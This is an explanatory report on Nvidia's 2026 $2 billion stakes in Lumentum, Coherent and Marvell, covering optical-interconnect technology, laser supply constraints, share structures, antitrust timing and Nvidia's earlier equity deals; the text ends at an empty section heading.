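# Nvidia's $2 billion stake in Marvell and its 2026 investments in Lumentum, Coherent and other suppliers

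## The companies, the parts they make and how a corporate stake works

In March 2026 Nvidia, the largest seller of chips for artificial intelligence, invested $2 billion in each of three smaller American companies. On 2 March it bought shares in Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and other parts for sending data along optical fibre. On 31 March it bought shares in Marvell, a chip designer with a large business in optical links and a smaller one helping Amazon and other big Nvidia customers develop their own AI chips. The $6 billion total was a little less than a week of Nvidia's revenue at the time. As recently as 2025, $2 billion was more than Lumentum's revenue for a full year.

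### What the four companies sell

Nvidia is best known for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and that AI companies use to train and run their models. It now also sells most of the other electronics in an AI data centre, including general-purpose processors, network cards, switches and whole racks. In the quarter to April 2026 Nvidia took in $81.6 billion, of which $60.4 billion came from data-centre computing and $14.8 billion from data-centre networking. Revenue from networking, the part of Nvidia's business that needs lasers, had tripled in a year. Much of the networking business grew out of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment that Nvidia bought for $6.9 billion in 2020, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Strategic Investments in Optical Interconnects*.

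Marvell is best known for custom chips but earns more from optical products. Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports revenue of about $8.2 billion for the year to January 2026, three-quarters of it from data centres. Optical products made up roughly half of the data-centre revenue, or about $3 billion, and custom silicon about a quarter, or about $1.5 billion. Most of Marvell's optical products are the electronics at either end of the fibre, such as signal processors and amplifiers.

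Companies such as Lumentum and Coherent make the parts that produce the light. Lumentum (2026) reported revenue of $3.01 billion for the year to June 2026, up 83%. Two-thirds came from components, mainly lasers, and the rest from finished systems. Its products include optical circuit switches, which use tiny moving mirrors to steer a beam from one fibre to another without turning it back into electricity. Coherent is bigger and more varied, with revenue of $7.12 billion over the same period and about 51,000 employees. It makes complete transceivers (the devices that convert between electrical signals and light) and many of the parts inside them. According to Coherent's *Form 10-K* (2026), its industrial lasers are used to weld car batteries and bleach jeans.

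### From a processor to a fibre

When a GPU finishes its share of a calculation, it sends the result to the other GPUs that need it. GPUs in the same rack receive it over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection, which runs through copper cables and a dedicated switch chip. To reach a GPU in another rack, the data goes through a network card to a network switch, which reads the address and selects the output port.

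A pluggable transceiver, a module about the size of a stick of chewing gum, sits at the edge of the switch. A signal processor inside it, perhaps Marvell's, cleans up the electrical signal and encodes it. A laser from Lumentum, Coherent or a competitor supplies the light, and a modulator varies the beam to carry the data. The beam travels down the fibre to a second transceiver, where a photodiode turns it into a weak current. An amplifier and another signal processor recover the original bits, and the receiving switch sends them to the destination GPU.

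Converting signals between electricity and light is expensive and uses power, so engineers use copper wherever they can. But an electrical signal fades along a copper wire, and it fades faster at higher data rates. Each faster generation of links therefore has a shorter reach, unless the chips at both ends use more power to transmit the signal and repair it on arrival. Light in a fibre loses almost nothing over the length of a building, but copper is still the better choice over short distances because it avoids the conversion. Nvidia's current NVL72 racks, with 72 GPUs each, use copper internally for this reason.

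NAND Research estimates that cables and transceivers account for up to half the cost of an AI network and more than half its power draw, but it gives no measurement behind the figures and does paid work for technology companies. There is less doubt that connectivity is becoming more important. Lightwave's *NVIDIA's $4B investment in Coherent and Lumentum reflects AI scale needs* quotes analysts at the market-research firm Yole Group, who expect connectivity to replace computing power as the next bottleneck. By August 2026, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, was citing orders that he saw as the first signs of optics moving inside the rack.

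### Co-packaged optics

In an ordinary switch, the electrical signal crosses the circuit board from the switch chip to the transceiver at the front panel. At current speeds, even this short trip damages the signal enough that the transceiver's processor must rebuild it. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light right beside the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path to almost nothing and removes much of the repair work. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $4B in co-packaged optics suppliers Lumentum, Coherent* (2026) dates Nvidia's first two switch families with co-packaged optics to March 2025.

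The design has drawbacks. A technician can easily replace a failed pluggable transceiver, whereas a fault in the optics beside the switch chip may put the whole switch out of service. Lasers are also sensitive to heat, and a switch chip gives off a lot of it. Manufacturers therefore tend to keep the laser in a separate, replaceable module and bring its light to the chip by fibre. One laser then has to feed several data channels, so it must be much more powerful than the laser in a pluggable transceiver.

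Coherent and Lumentum both make such lasers, and Coherent also sells the external module, special fibre and photonic chips used with them. The change could both hurt and help Marvell. It removes some of the need for signal processors in transceivers, but Marvell has been acquiring companies that work on the newer technology, most recently Celestial AI, which develops optical connections between chips.

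Little of this was earning money when Nvidia invested. *Coherent Q4 FY 2026 Earnings* (Burke, 2026) reported that Coherent expected its first co-packaged revenue in the last quarter of 2026, and revenue from links inside the rack only in the second half of 2027.

### Why laser supply grows slowly

Silicon barely emits light, so manufacturers build data-centre lasers from indium phosphide, a crystal that emits at infrared wavelengths suited to fibre. Few factories can work with it, and they are small by chip-industry standards. Coherent is still moving from three-inch to six-inch wafers, while leading silicon plants use twelve-inch ones. Doubling the diameter quadruples the area, and Coherent's finance chief, Sherri Luther, said the change gives roughly four times the output at about half the cost.

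To add this capacity, a company has to install the equipment, learn to grow and cut the material with few defects, and then qualify the line, which means proving in tests that the lasers meet their specification and will last. Coherent also buys its blank indium phosphide discs from outside suppliers, so those suppliers have to increase their output too.

In August 2026 Coherent was on course to double its indium phosphide output by the end of September, a quarter early, and planned to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, said laser output, not assembly or testing, still limited transceiver sales. Coherent's customers had signed contracts running to the end of the decade, typically with take-or-pay minimums, under which the buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it still wants the goods. These contracts support Anderson's account, even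 though a supplier has an interest in talking up scarcity, because buyers who expected plentiful lasers would have little reason to accept such terms.

### Custom accelerators and the links between chips

A custom accelerator, or XPU, is an AI chip designed for one customer. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are examples. The customer decides what the chip should do, and a design house helps turn that plan into a design a factory can produce. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership* names Marvell and Broadcom as the two dominant firms in this business and lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Marvell's clients.

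Large cloud companies want such chips mainly because Nvidia's are expensive. Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 74% for the quarter ending in October 2026, meaning that of every $100 a customer spends, about $26 covers the cost of producing the goods. A cloud company with its own chip keeps part of the other $74. It can also leave out functions its software never uses and bargain with Nvidia from a stronger position. But it must pay for years of design work and for the design house's profit, and it gives up some of the software written for Nvidia's GPUs. A custom chip is therefore worthwhile only for a company that will use it in very large numbers.

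AI chips have to exchange data constantly, whoever designs them, because a large AI model is too big for any one chip. Nvidia connects its chips with NVLink. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell* classes NVLink as a "scale-up" network, which joins processors within a rack, rather than a "scale-out" network, which joins racks to each other. NVLink is fast enough for the GPUs in a rack to work almost as one big processor. It is proprietary, and for years customers who wanted it had to buy Nvidia's processors.

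NVLink Fusion, a programme Nvidia announced in May 2025, loosened that rule. It lets other companies build chips that plug into NVLink, so a cloud company could put its own accelerator in a rack alongside Nvidia's general-purpose processors and switches. Nvidia requires every such system to include at least one Nvidia product, so it earns something even from a customer who has stopped buying its GPUs, though much less than from a full Nvidia rack. Samsung's chip-manufacturing arm and the processor designer Arm joined in late 2025. Marvell was a partner before Nvidia owned any of its shares.

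UALink is the rival approach, an open standard for the same short, fast connections. Its backers include AMD, Intel and Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware. Any company can design to the published specification, so a data centre could in principle combine accelerators and switches from several suppliers without any Nvidia parts. NVLink has the advantage of already being in many racks. Each chip designer that adopts NVLink weakens the case for a second standard, and Futurum's *Will NVIDIA Investment Accelerate Marvell's XPU Growth?* lists that effect on UALink among the things to watch after the Marvell deal.

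### How one company takes a stake in another

An investor who buys shares on the stock exchange pays the seller, and the company receives nothing. In a private placement, the company creates new shares, sells them directly to a chosen investor and receives the cash. US securities law exempts such sales from the registration that a public offering requires. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company.

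Coherent sold Nvidia new shares of common stock, the ordinary kind that trades on the exchange. Lumentum and Marvell sold it convertible preferred stock, a separate class that the holder can exchange for common stock at a set price or ratio. For example, a preferred share with a stated value of $1,000 and a conversion price of $50 would convert into 20 common shares. Counting it on an "as-converted basis" means treating it as those 20 shares before it has been exchanged.

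Preferred stock usually puts its holder ahead of common shareholders, with a fixed dividend or first claim on the assets if the company closes, but Nvidia's preferred stock in Lumentum and Marvell carries neither right. Under the terms in Lumentum's *Form 8-K* (2026) and Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), Nvidia receives the same dividends as common shareholders, calculated as if its shares had been converted to common stock. It ranks equally with them in a liquidation and cannot demand its money back. It also votes with them, except in the election of directors.

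That exception probably explains why the two companies chose preferred stock. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a 1976 antitrust law, requires the buyer of a large block of voting shares to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the purchase. The law defines voting shares as those that carry a vote for directors. Preferred shares without that vote can change hands at once, and any waiting period applies later, when the holder wants to convert them. Both companies closed their sales on the day they signed. Coherent also closed its sale of common stock on the day it signed, and its *Form 8-K* (2026) does not mention a waiting period.

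A company can also secure a supplier's goods through purchase commitments and capacity rights. With a purchase commitment, it promises to order a stated amount over several years. Capacity rights give it a claim on a share of the supplier's future production, which matters most when supply is short. Nvidia's agreements with Lumentum and Coherent include both, but they are nonexclusive, so the two suppliers can still sell to others. SiliconANGLE reported that the $2 billion sums included the purchase commitments, but Nvidia (2026), on the Lumentum deal, and Coherent (2026), on its own, both describe the investment as an addition to the supply agreement.

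If a laser maker with 100 million shares worth $50 each needed $500 million for a factory, a customer could buy 10 million new shares at that price. The customer would then own 10 million of 110 million shares, or about 9% of the company, but the laser maker would not owe it any lasers. The stake would be worth $800 million if the share price rose to $80, and $200 million if it fell to $20.

Alternatively, the customer could pay the same $500 million in advance for five million lasers at $100 each. It would own no part of the laser maker, so it would gain nothing from a higher share price. The laser maker would record the payment as a liability and count it as revenue only as it shipped the lasers. Once it had shipped them all, neither company would owe the other anything.

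Either way, the laser maker gets money for the factory. But a customer that both buys shares and signs a purchase commitment pays $500 million for the shares now and pays for the lasers as they arrive. Only the payments for the lasers count as the laser maker's revenue.

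## Nvidia's equity deals before March 2026

Nvidia had invested in other companies for years before 2026, mostly in small amounts. It joined other investors in funding rounds for startups including the robot maker Figure AI and the cloud company Lambda, according to Converge Digest. In January 2024, Nvidia valued all its shares in private companies at $1.3 billion. That value rose to $3.4 billion a year later and $22.3 billion in January 2026, according to a note from Nvidia's annual report in edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026).

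Most of that growth came within six months. Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2026 shows that net additions to its private holdings rose from just under $1 billion in the first half of the previous financial year (to July 2025) to about $16.5 billion in the second half (Nvidia, 2026). In September 2025 Nvidia also began agreeing to buy multi-billion-dollar stakes in publicly traded companies.

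The table shows the main deals. AI companies often describe data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Announced | Company | Amount | What Nvidia was to receive | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Intel | $5 billion | Common stock at $23.28 a share | Develop processors together for data centres and PCs |
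| 22 September 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | A stake on terms still to be agreed | Build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia systems |
| 28 October 2025 | Nokia | $1 billion | New shares at $6.01 each | Run mobile-network software on Nvidia chips and work on data-centre networks |
| 18 November 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | A stake, with no price or share type announced | Run Anthropic's models on Nvidia systems |
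| 1 December 2025 | Synopsys | $2 billion | Common stock at $414.79 a share | Speed up engineering software with Nvidia GPUs |
| 26 January 2026 | CoreWeave | $2 billion | Class A common stock at $87.20 a share | Build more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | $30 billion | A stake, in a round valuing OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money | Give OpenAI more capital and computing capacity |

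### Stakes in listed companies

Intel was struggling when Nvidia invested. A month earlier, Intel had agreed to let the US government take nearly 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. Under the partnership Intel (2025) announced, Intel will design and make custom processors for Nvidia's data-centre systems, using x86, the design for which most PC and server software is written. Intel will also sell PC chips that contain Nvidia graphics, and NVLink will connect the two companies' technology.

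Nvidia's price for its Intel shares was nearly 7% below their last closing price, according to Axios' *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Intel and co-develop chips* (2025), and the shares were up more than 22% on the afternoon of the announcement. The purchase needed antitrust clearance and closed on 26 December, after the Federal Trade Commission ended the waiting period early, according to investingLive's *Nvidia's $5bn Intel stake becomes official*. Nvidia received about 214.8 million shares, or roughly 4% of Intel, in a private placement.

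The price had stayed fixed for those 14 weeks while Intel's shares climbed. Nvidia's Form 13F for the end of 2025, a quarterly filing in which large investors list certain publicly traded holdings, shows the effect. edgar.tools' *NVIDIA CORP* lists the Intel stake at $7.9 billion on 31 December, $2.9 billion more than Nvidia had paid five days earlier. The Nokia and Synopsys stakes, which cost $3 billion together, were worth about $3.3 billion.

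Nokia, the Finnish network equipment maker, sold Nvidia 166.4 million new shares, or 2.9% of the enlarged company. Existing shareholders would normally have had the right to buy new shares first. According to Nokia's *Inside Information* (2025), the board considered the partnership a strong enough financial reason to set that right aside. Nokia plans to adapt its 5G and 6G mobile network software to run on Nvidia's chips. The two companies also agreed to look at using Nokia's switches and optical technology in Nvidia's future data-centre systems, but announced no order.

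Synopsys makes software for designing chips and testing the designs before production. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Buys $2 Billion of Chip Software Maker Synopsys Stock* (2025) put Nvidia's stake at 2.6%. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Synopsys, reported in *Synopsys in $2 Billion Private Placement and Strategic Partnership With NVIDIA* (2025) that the parties signed and closed the private placement on the same day.

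Much engineering software still runs on general-purpose processors. Synopsys plans to move more of its software to GPUs so that engineers can simulate chips, cars and aircraft faster and in more detail (Synopsys, 2025). The two companies agreed to market the results together, and Nvidia could gain new GPU buyers if the plan works. The partnership is not exclusive, so Synopsys can still work with Nvidia's competitors.

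CoreWeave rents out computing power from data centres filled with Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia owned 24.3 million CoreWeave shares at the end of 2025. In 2026 it bought another 22.9 million for $2 billion, nearly doubling its stake, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called CoreWeave a key customer and the deal an example of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers.

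Besides selling shares to Nvidia, CoreWeave planned to use Nvidia's "financial strength" to obtain land, power and building shells more quickly (CoreWeave, 2026). A landlord or power company may hesitate to sign a long contract with a young business that has large debts, and Nvidia's backing makes the risk easier to accept. By January 2026, Nvidia had provided $3.5 billion of such guarantees to early-stage companies. If one of these companies defaults, Nvidia may have to cover the company's obligations and can choose to take over the lease.

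### The OpenAI and Anthropic commitments

Nvidia's largest announcement by far, and its least certain, concerned OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Nvidia (2025) announced the plan in September as a letter of intent, which sets out what the parties hope to agree on and usually leaves them free to withdraw. Nvidia would invest in stages as each gigawatt of its systems went into service, beginning in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks.

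In December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the OpenAI deal was still at the letter-of-intent stage, Fortune (2025) reported. On 1 February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026). In its annual report, filed on 25 February, Nvidia warned that there might be no deal.

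Two days later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $30 billion from Nvidia, $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI was valued at $840 billion including the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion corresponds to about 3.6% of the company. The announcement includes 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, half the amount in the September plan, with 3 for running OpenAI's models and 2 for training them. It does not mention the earlier $100 billion or tie payments to computing capacity.

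Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a three-way deal with Nvidia and Microsoft. It promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where its models would run on Nvidia hardware (Anthropic, 2025). It also planned to contract for up to a gigawatt more. In return, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

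Amazon, which designs its own Trainium chips, remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. The deal therefore gave Nvidia a larger role as a supplier to a customer that had an alternative to its chips. Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to tune Anthropic's models to Nvidia's chips, and future Nvidia chips to Anthropic's models.

### Customers, suppliers and partners

Each of the six companies belongs to more than one of three groups: customers that use Nvidia's chips, suppliers to Nvidia, and partners or rivals whose products have to work with Nvidia's.

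| Company | Customer | Supplier | Partner or rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Buys Nvidia systems and rents them out | | Offers software that Nvidia may include in its recommended designs |
| OpenAI | Uses Nvidia systems, largely through cloud companies | | Coordinates its software plans with Nvidia's hardware plans |
| Anthropic | Uses Nvidia systems through Azure | | Works with Nvidia on matching models and chips |
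| Intel | Will put Nvidia graphics in its PC chips | Will make custom processors for Nvidia | Competes with Nvidia in chips |
| Nokia | | May provide switches and optical technology | Adapts mobile-network software to Nvidia chips |
| Synopsys | | Sells software for designing chips | Adapts engineering software to Nvidia GPUs |

CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly customers of Nvidia. When Nvidia invests in them, some of the money can return as orders, either directly or through a cloud company. For example, OpenAI pays CoreWeave to use Nvidia chips in CoreWeave's data centres. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and has also invested in OpenAI.

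Nvidia sells little directly to OpenAI, which makes the size of this business hard to measure. Nvidia estimates in the Management's Discussion and Analysis section of its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from cloud companies. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself.

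Intel is the hardest to classify because it has competed with Nvidia for years but will now make processors for Nvidia and use Nvidia's graphics technology in its own products. Nokia and Synopsys are closer to partners. Their deals would extend Nvidia's chips into work that other processors do today. Nokia might also supply Nvidia, while anything Synopsys supplies to Nvidia is separate from the announced partnership.

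### How Nvidia paid

In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's operations generated $102.7 billion of cash, up from $64.1 billion the year before. Nvidia spent about one week's worth of that cash, $2 billion, on each of its stakes in Synopsys and CoreWeave. Revenue grew 65% to $215.9 billion. Other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips, so it needs relatively little of its cash for factories, and its capital expenditure for the year was $6.1 billion.

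Nvidia's largest use of the cash was $40.4 billion in share buybacks. About $48 billion remained after capital expenditure, buybacks, dividends and other financing payments. Nvidia invested a little over half of that, putting $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds and $8 billion into Intel, Nokia and Synopsys. It also paid to license technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, but received no shares in the company.

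Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Its total includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities, which appears to cover both shares and the bonds in which Nvidia keeps spare cash. Nvidia held $39.1 billion of bonds and other marketable debt at the end of the year, so the $70 billion is not a reliable measure of what it spent on stakes.

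On 25 January 2026 Nvidia's balance sheet included $12.9 billion of shares in listed companies and $22.3 billion of private holdings. Another $4.8 billion of listed shares appeared under "other assets" because they carry sale restrictions, some lasting until December 2027. Together these holdings came to about $40 billion, almost a fifth of Nvidia's total assets. That total excludes Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI, which came a month later.

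Nvidia could not easily have sold these holdings to pay for new ones. Private shares have no ready market, and $10.5 billion of the listed shares were under short-term sale restrictions. But Nvidia had $49.7 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, against borrowings of $8.5 billion, so it could pay for several more $2 billion stakes without borrowing or selling anything.

### Combining shares with supply

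The AI developers and CoreWeave, which received money from Nvidia, planned to use more of its products. Intel was to supply Nvidia with processors, but the two companies announced no minimum order. Nvidia planned only to explore using Nokia's optical technology.

Nvidia was already securing scarce parts by placing orders it could not cancel, paying premiums and giving suppliers deposits to reserve future capacity, according to its annual report. On 2 March 2026 it combined share purchases with supply agreements in its deals with both Lumentum and Coherent.

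## The Lumentum and Coherent stakes of 2 March 2026

Nvidia was already a customer of Lumentum and Coherent when it invested in them. Its Spectrum-X network switches used Lumentum's lasers and Coherent's silicon photonics (silicon chips that guide and modulate light), according to *Nvidia backs Lumentum and Coherent with $4BN cash investment* (2026) on the trade site optics.org.

### Why Nvidia needed more lasers

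Nvidia has two families of switches with co-packaged optics: Spectrum-X Photonics for Ethernet networks and Quantum-X Photonics for InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Both still need powerful lasers in separate modules, which Coherent supplies, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Breaks Ground on Expanded Texas Facility, Scaling AI’s Optical Backbone*.

Bigger clusters also need more links. Futurum analyst Brendan Burke (2026) estimated in *NVIDIA’s $4B Optics Bet Signals Photonics as AI’s Next Bottleneck* that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs needs hundreds of thousands of optical links. He wrote that at 800 gigabits per second, copper is no longer practical even for connecting most servers to the switch at the end of their row.

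NVLink will add a new source of demand for lasers, which its connections in today's racks do not use. Nvidia's planned NVL576 system joins eight racks of 72 GPUs so that all 576 work as one. The racks are too far apart for copper links, so Nvidia plans to connect them with light.

### How much laser output was already sold

In February 2026, a month before Nvidia invested, Lumentum disclosed an order worth several hundred million dollars for co-packaged optics lasers, with delivery in the first half of 2027. By May, its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, had told investors that the company's wafer plants in Japan had no spare capacity and that it was shipping far less than customers wanted. Lumentum had to choose which customers to supply, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue grows 90% year-on-year to $808.4m* (2026).

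Hurlston said demand for electro-absorption modulated lasers exceeded supply by more than 30%, MarketBeat reported. These chips combine a laser and a modulator and go into pluggable transceivers. The gap was wider for pump lasers, which boost signals on long fibre routes, according to Converge Digest's *Lumentum Revenue Soars 90% as AI Data Center Optics Drive Record Quarter*. Burke had cited reports in March that demand for transceivers was twice the supply, but he did not name a source. Lumentum's 30% figure is the better guide, though it covers only one company's lasers.

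The shortage seems to have lasted. In May, Hurlston expected Lumentum to be sold out through 2028 (Sherwood News, *Lumentum reports better-than-expected Q3 earnings, Q4 guidance above estimates*, 2026). By October he was saying 2029 (Holloway, *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*, 2026). Both statements came after the Nvidia deal, so Nvidia's purchase commitment is probably part of the reason Lumentum had so little left to sell.

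Coherent's position is harder to sum up in a single figure because it puts many of its lasers into its own transceivers. Anderson said in May that Coherent was "rapidly expanding capacity to meet demand" (Coherent, 2026). Its customers have also signed long take-or-pay contracts, which suggests a lasting shortage.

### What Nvidia bought

Nvidia paid each company $2 billion in cash through a private placement.

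| | Lumentum | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of share | Convertible preferred stock | Common stock |
| Number of shares | 2,876,415 | 7,788,161 |
| Price per share | $695.31 | $256.80 |
| Nvidia's ownership | 3.9% at the end of March, as converted | About 4.0%, using the August share count |
| Vote for directors | Not until Nvidia converts | Yes |
| Products under capacity rights | Advanced laser components | Advanced lasers and optical networking products |

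Nvidia paid close to the market price for both stakes. NAND Research put Lumentum's market value in early March at about $50 billion, or roughly $700 a share, and Coherent's at $48.5 billion, or about $258 a share. These values are too rounded to rule out a small discount or premium, but they make one as large as the nearly 7% discount Nvidia got at Intel unlikely. Shares in both companies rose sharply after the announcement, giving Nvidia an immediate gain on paper.

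Nvidia's percentage stakes are similar because investors valued the two companies almost equally, even though Coherent had three times Lumentum's revenue. Lumentum's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 71.7 million common shares at the end of March. Adding Nvidia's 2.9 million gives 74.6 million, and Nvidia's stake is 3.9% of that total. Coherent had 195.8 million shares on 10 August, including those it had sold to Nvidia.

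By 30 April, Nvidia's stake in Lumentum had shrunk to 3.6% because the number of Lumentum's common shares had risen to 77.8 million. The extra shares probably went to holders of Lumentum's convertible debt, who can exchange their bonds for stock. If all of them did so and employees received all the shares due to them, Nvidia would own about 3%.

### The rights attached to the Lumentum shares

The Lumentum preferred stock is worth about the same to Nvidia as common stock. Each preferred share converts into one common share, and the main difference is that preferred shareholders cannot vote for directors. Nvidia has no right to buy new shares to maintain its percentage stake when Lumentum issues more stock.

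Nvidia can convert its preferred stock into common stock at any time after any waiting period under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act ends. It can also sell the preferred stock to an outside buyer, in which case the shares become common stock just before the sale closes. Lumentum cannot change the terms to Nvidia's disadvantage without the consent of whoever holds most of the preferred stock, which was Nvidia when Lumentum sold it.

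If Lumentum is sold, preferred and common shareholders divide the proceeds as if Nvidia had already converted its preferred shares, according to the certificate in Lumentum's Form 8-K. Nvidia can vote on a sale but has no special right to block one. These terms became relevant later in 2026, when Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum.

### Why the two companies sold different kinds of shares

Neither company's filing explains why Lumentum sold preferred stock and Coherent sold common stock. The antitrust waiting period is probably the reason for Lumentum's choice, but Coherent closed its sale just as quickly.

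Coherent could also have issued preferred stock, which its board can do without asking common shareholders, according to the company's risk factors. The difference between the two deals more likely comes from how the companies and Nvidia handled the antitrust rules. US law exempts some purchases of up to 10% of a company's voting shares if the buyer is a passive investor, and it also allows a buyer to file for clearance before signing a final contract. Nvidia may have used one of these routes for Coherent and not for Lumentum.

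This is inference, and both routes leave questions. Nvidia was also agreeing to develop technology with Coherent, which makes it less clearly a passive investor. And if Nvidia had obtained clearance for Coherent in advance, it could presumably have done the same for Lumentum. The difference may reflect more cautious legal advice at Lumentum. Lumentum's certificate requires Nvidia to wait for antitrust clearance only "if applicable", which leaves open whether Nvidia would need clearance at all.

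The choice has had modest effects. Nvidia has no say over who sits on Lumentum's board until it converts its preferred shares, and it has about 4% of the vote at Coherent. Preferred shares are often missing from Form 13F, so the Lumentum stake is harder to follow in Nvidia's filings.

### The supply agreements

Nvidia made purchase commitments to both companies, but the announcements describe the agreements only as "multiyear" and the sums as "multibillion". They don't give an amount, an end date, prices or any penalty if Nvidia orders less than it promised. Optics.org described the $2 billion investments as "in exchange for" purchase commitments, which is misleading because Nvidia was buying both the shares and the products.

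Outsiders cannot tell from the word "multibillion" whether Nvidia became a large customer of Lumentum or the dominant one. A hypothetical commitment of $3 billion over five years would average $600 million a year, about a fifth of Lumentum's revenue in the year to June 2026. A commitment of $10 billion over the same period would average $2 billion a year, about two-thirds of that revenue.

In November 2026, Lumentum announced a second major design win for co-packaged optics and near-packaged optics, a similar approach that places the optics close to the chip but in a separate package. The win came with purchase commitments of more than $5 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026).

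The capacity rights are just as vague. NAND Research describes them as "priority access" to components, but the announcements mention only access, not priority over other customers. The rights could still matter. Hurlston said in May that Lumentum was trying to divide its products fairly among customers, and a customer with a contractual claim depends less on his judgment of what is fair.

The agreement with Coherent covers a wider range of products. Besides lasers, it gives Nvidia access to five more product families related to co-packaged optics, according to Coherent's Form 8-K, which does not name them. That spring, Coherent's management was promoting complete external laser modules and fibre attach units, which line up optical fibres with a chip, according to Futurum Group's *Coherent Q3 FY 2026*, so both are probably among the five.

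Lumentum and Coherent can still sell to Nvidia's competitors. This suits them, because a factory is easier to pay for with several customers than with one. It may also help Nvidia with customers such as Meta and Microsoft, which Burke noted want co-packaged optics in replaceable modules so that they do not depend on one supplier. He thought the nonexclusive agreements would let Nvidia support that approach as well as its own designs.

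### Why Nvidia chose two suppliers

Burke saw the deals as a repeat of Nvidia's response to earlier shortages. In 2023 and 2024 a lack of advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory, limited production of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Nvidia paid in advance for packaging capacity and developed SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as sources of high-bandwidth memory. He argued that Nvidia was investing in two laser makers to bring forward supply that would otherwise take years to arrive.

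Burke also thought that Lumentum and Coherent did different jobs, with Lumentum specialising in high-power laser chips and Coherent stronger in packaging and in the connectors between fibre and chip. NAND Research gave another reason, that Nvidia wanted the two companies to compete to keep prices down.

These explanations fit together only if the companies' products overlap, because otherwise Nvidia would need both companies to build a single switch and neither could replace the other. Both make high-power lasers, and Nvidia has capacity rights to lasers from each. Lumentum is also moving further into Coherent's market. By August it had a first order for complete external laser modules, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. Nvidia therefore has some protection if one company falls behind, and probably more in lasers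 than in other parts.

Lumentum and Coherent both need indium, and Burke warned that China dominates the world's supply. Having two suppliers would not protect Nvidia from a shortage that affects both. New American laser factories would still depend on Chinese indium unless their suppliers found it elsewhere.

### Why Nvidia did not buy either company

Nvidia spent $4 billion in total for about 4% of each company. Buying both companies outright would have cost nearly $100 billion at NAND Research's valuations, before the premium that shareholders usually demand in a takeover. Lumentum's value had risen about tenfold in a year, to roughly 24 times its annual revenue. Coherent's had nearly quadrupled, to about eight times revenue.

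NAND Research calls these valuations "prohibitive", which is probably too strong. They made a takeover unattractive for Nvidia but did not rule it out. Nvidia had almost $50 billion in cash and marketable debt in January 2026 and could have paid partly in its own shares. Marvell, a much smaller company, later agreed to buy Lumentum.

Antitrust law was probably the larger obstacle. Lumentum and Coherent also supply telephone companies and other businesses, and NAND Research expected regulators in the United States, the European Union and China to object if Nvidia took control of parts that its competitors need. In 2022, Nvidia gave up its planned $40 billion purchase of the processor designer Arm after US regulators sued to stop it. Regulators have much less reason to object to a 4% stake with no exclusive rights.

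A takeover could also have damaged the supply that Nvidia wanted to protect. NAND Research argued that buying one company would alarm the other and might push it towards Nvidia's competitors. The acquired company's customers would have had reason to leave too, since they would be relying on a rival for their lasers. Nvidia would also have acquired businesses it had no obvious use for, such as Coherent's industrial lasers.

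It is less obvious why Nvidia bought shares as well as signing the supply agreements. Lumentum had other sources of money. Earlier in the same financial year it had raised $1.25 billion by selling convertible bonds, according to its Form 10-Q. A large purchase commitment from Nvidia would have made further borrowing easier.

A supplier that sells shares to fund a factory never has to repay the money. If demand for lasers falls before the factory opens, Nvidia's stake loses value, but Lumentum and Coherent owe Nvidia nothing extra. Burke wrote that the investment gave both companies the financial certainty to commit to new production lines. Nvidia gains if its own orders make the suppliers more valuable.

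NAND Research also expected Nvidia to gain influence over the suppliers' research plans. The shares give it little influence, since a 4% stake carries few votes and the Lumentum stake carries none in board elections. Neither filing mentions a board seat. Nvidia's influence is more likely to come from the size of its orders and the joint research included in both agreements.

### What Lumentum has done since

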